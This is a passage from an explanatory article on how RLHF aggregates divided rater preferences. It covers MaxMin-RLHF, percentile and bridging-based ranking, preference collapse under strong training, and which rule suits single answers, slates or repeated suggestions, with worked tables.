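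Chakraborty and colleagues tested a model trained on one combined reward using IMDB film reviews. A majority preferred positive sentiment regardless of length, and a minority preferred conciseness regardless of sentiment. The model wrote very positive text but ignored conciseness. They also proved a lower bound on how far such a model falls short for each group, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. In experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, they report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods.

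The main objection is that the method relies on comparing rewards between groups. Adding 5 to every reward in one group leaves that group's predicted votes unchanged but could change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group, because pairwise votes don't determine it.

The preferences of small groups are also hard to learn. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, and that the groups' reward models should share a learned representation instead of being trained separately. A very small or extreme group could also have a large influence on everyone's results, because the MaxMin objective ignores group size.

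A developer who knows which group a user belongs to can tailor responses to that group instead of giving everyone the same mixture. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture provides an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred response provides 1.

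One method learns from a single comparison per user and gives every group the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. Groups can overlap, which makes this harder because a young doctor, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one mixture of responses. In a test with votes simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The benefit depends on knowing something about users that predicts their taste.

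### Judging an output by its lowest scores

Some developers want to rank an output lower if part of the population dislikes it. If they have a distribution of scores for each output, they can rank outputs by a low percentile instead of the mean. For example, they could use the 10th percentile, which is the score below which a tenth of the distribution lies.

The categorical fit to the running example gives the following results.

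| Output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 4 |

At the 10th percentile, M ranks first and A second, with both contested outputs last. The median gives the same ranking as the 55 raters, and the 90th percentile ranks both contested outputs first. A developer can therefore favour or penalise contested outputs by choosing a different percentile from the same distributions.

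Siththaranjan and colleagues used a cautious rule of this kind to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may be rated helpful but harmful, so a model trained on votes about both qualities can give it a wide distribution of scores. The cautious rule greatly reduced how often the preference model scored jailbroken responses above safe ones.

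This is good evidence for using low percentiles when low scores represent harm, but weaker evidence when raters disagree about taste. A joke that 85% of people love would have a low 10th-percentile score if the other 15% hated it, so the rule would choose a duller joke that everyone found tolerable.

The rule also relies on an estimate of spread, which anonymous votes alone don't determine. Developers sometimes apply a similar penalty because they are unsure of an output's true score, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one formula for that penalty, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Unlike that uncertainty, disagreement doesn't shrink as votes accumulate, so a penalty for it would lower a contested output's score permanently.

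### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people with different viewpoints all rate well. X uses it for Community Notes, a system in which users write notes to add context to posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Its core formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The algorithm learns these viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It ranks notes by i_n, the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint.

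Suppose users have viewpoints of +1 or −1, μ and i_u are zero, and a helpful rating counts as 1. The table compares two notes, with 90 users on one side and 10 on the other.

| Note | Helpful to the 90 | Helpful to the 10 | Average rating | Bridging score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Broadly liked | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The contested note has a much higher average but a lower bridging score, because the formula attributes half of its appeal to viewpoint. In the running example, suppose each rater calls their top two outputs helpful. The bridging scores would be 1 for M, 0.5 for L and R, and 0 for A. This rule would rank M first but, unlike the 10th percentile, would place L and R above A.

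In 2022, when the service was still called Birdwatch, its developers reported that people who saw notes chosen by this method were less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to. This result supports using the method for fact-checking, where agreement between raters who usually disagree is some evidence that a note is accurate. It doesn't establish that the method would choose better poems or advice.

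The main objection to bridging is that it can suppress something accurate or valuable because one side dislikes it. Most proposed notes never gain enough support across viewpoints to appear. In the Pell Grant example, information that helps low-income students would score poorly if high-income students found it irrelevant. The method also needs several ratings from each person, and it finds only the divisions that appear in those ratings.

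### How training can erase a split

Even if a score reflects a divided vote accurately, training on that score can remove the division from a model's answers. Suppose L and R are the only two responses, L wins 55% of the votes, and the original model produces each half of the time. Bradley–Terry gives L a lead of 0.20 in log-odds, or 35 Elo points. Halpern and colleagues call β, which sets how hard training pushes toward high scores, the tilt strength. By the formula given earlier, the odds of L become

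(55/45)^β.

| Tilt strength β | L after a 55–45 vote | L after a 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | More than 99.9% |

At a tilt strength of 1, the model's answers match the raters' 55–45 vote. At 20, the model almost never gives R, although 45% of raters prefer it. The reward model's scores still reproduce the vote, but a user who sees only the model's answers would have little sign that raters disagree.

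With all four outputs from the running example, training amplifies Borda's choice instead of the majority's. If the original model produces each output equally often, the fitted scores give M 39%, L 27%, R 20% and A 14% at a tilt strength of 1. At a strength of 10, M rises to 98%, while L falls to 2% and R to 0.1%.

Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse and cite research showing that stronger training can amplify majority views and reduce the variety of responses. Nash learning has the same tendency. In the two-response example, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, it would produce L 62% of the time at a tilt strength of 10 and 99% of the time at 100. The two methods' tilt strengths aren't directly comparable because Nash learning uses win rates instead of log-odds, but R disappears under either method if the tilt is strong enough.

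Developers can limit the problem by lowering the tilt strength, though this also weakens training against answers that everyone dislikes. They can also train several models on different preferences and sample from them, as Halpern and colleagues suggest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares training on one fixed set of priorities with an idealised alternative that keeps a wider range of responses and chooses among them once the user's priorities are known.

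### Which rule suits which purpose?

The best rule depends on whether people receive one answer, choose from several, or return for new answers. The table uses the values given earlier for the running example.

| What users receive | Average for the 55 | Average for the 45 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L every time | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| M every time | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| L 55% of the time, R 45% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
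| A choice between L and M | 10 | 5 | 7.8 |
| A choice between L and R | 10 | 8 | 9.1 |

A system that needs one default answer must choose between L and M. L has the higher average and majority support. Compared with L, M scores five points lower with the 55 raters and five points higher with the other 45. A school that needs one explanation for a whole class might reasonably choose M. A low percentile or a bridging rule is easier to justify when a bad answer could cause serious harm than when the outputs are jokes.

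For a slate of two answers, a proportional rule works much better here than taking the top two of the Bradley–Terry ranking, M and L, because it selects L and R, which include everyone's favourite. Users have to read two answers instead of one, and they benefit only if they can recognise the one that suits them. A slate is therefore better suited to gift ideas or writing styles than to two conflicting claims about a drug dose.

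A varied stream makes more sense when people ask repeatedly and can ignore what they don't like, as when someone looking for a story idea needs only one good suggestion. Following a randomly chosen rater's first choice each time gives a low average for a single answer, but after three answers a rater who likes L has a 91% chance of having seen L, and a rater who likes R has an 83% chance of having seen R. In the running example, a maximal lottery would suggest L all three times.
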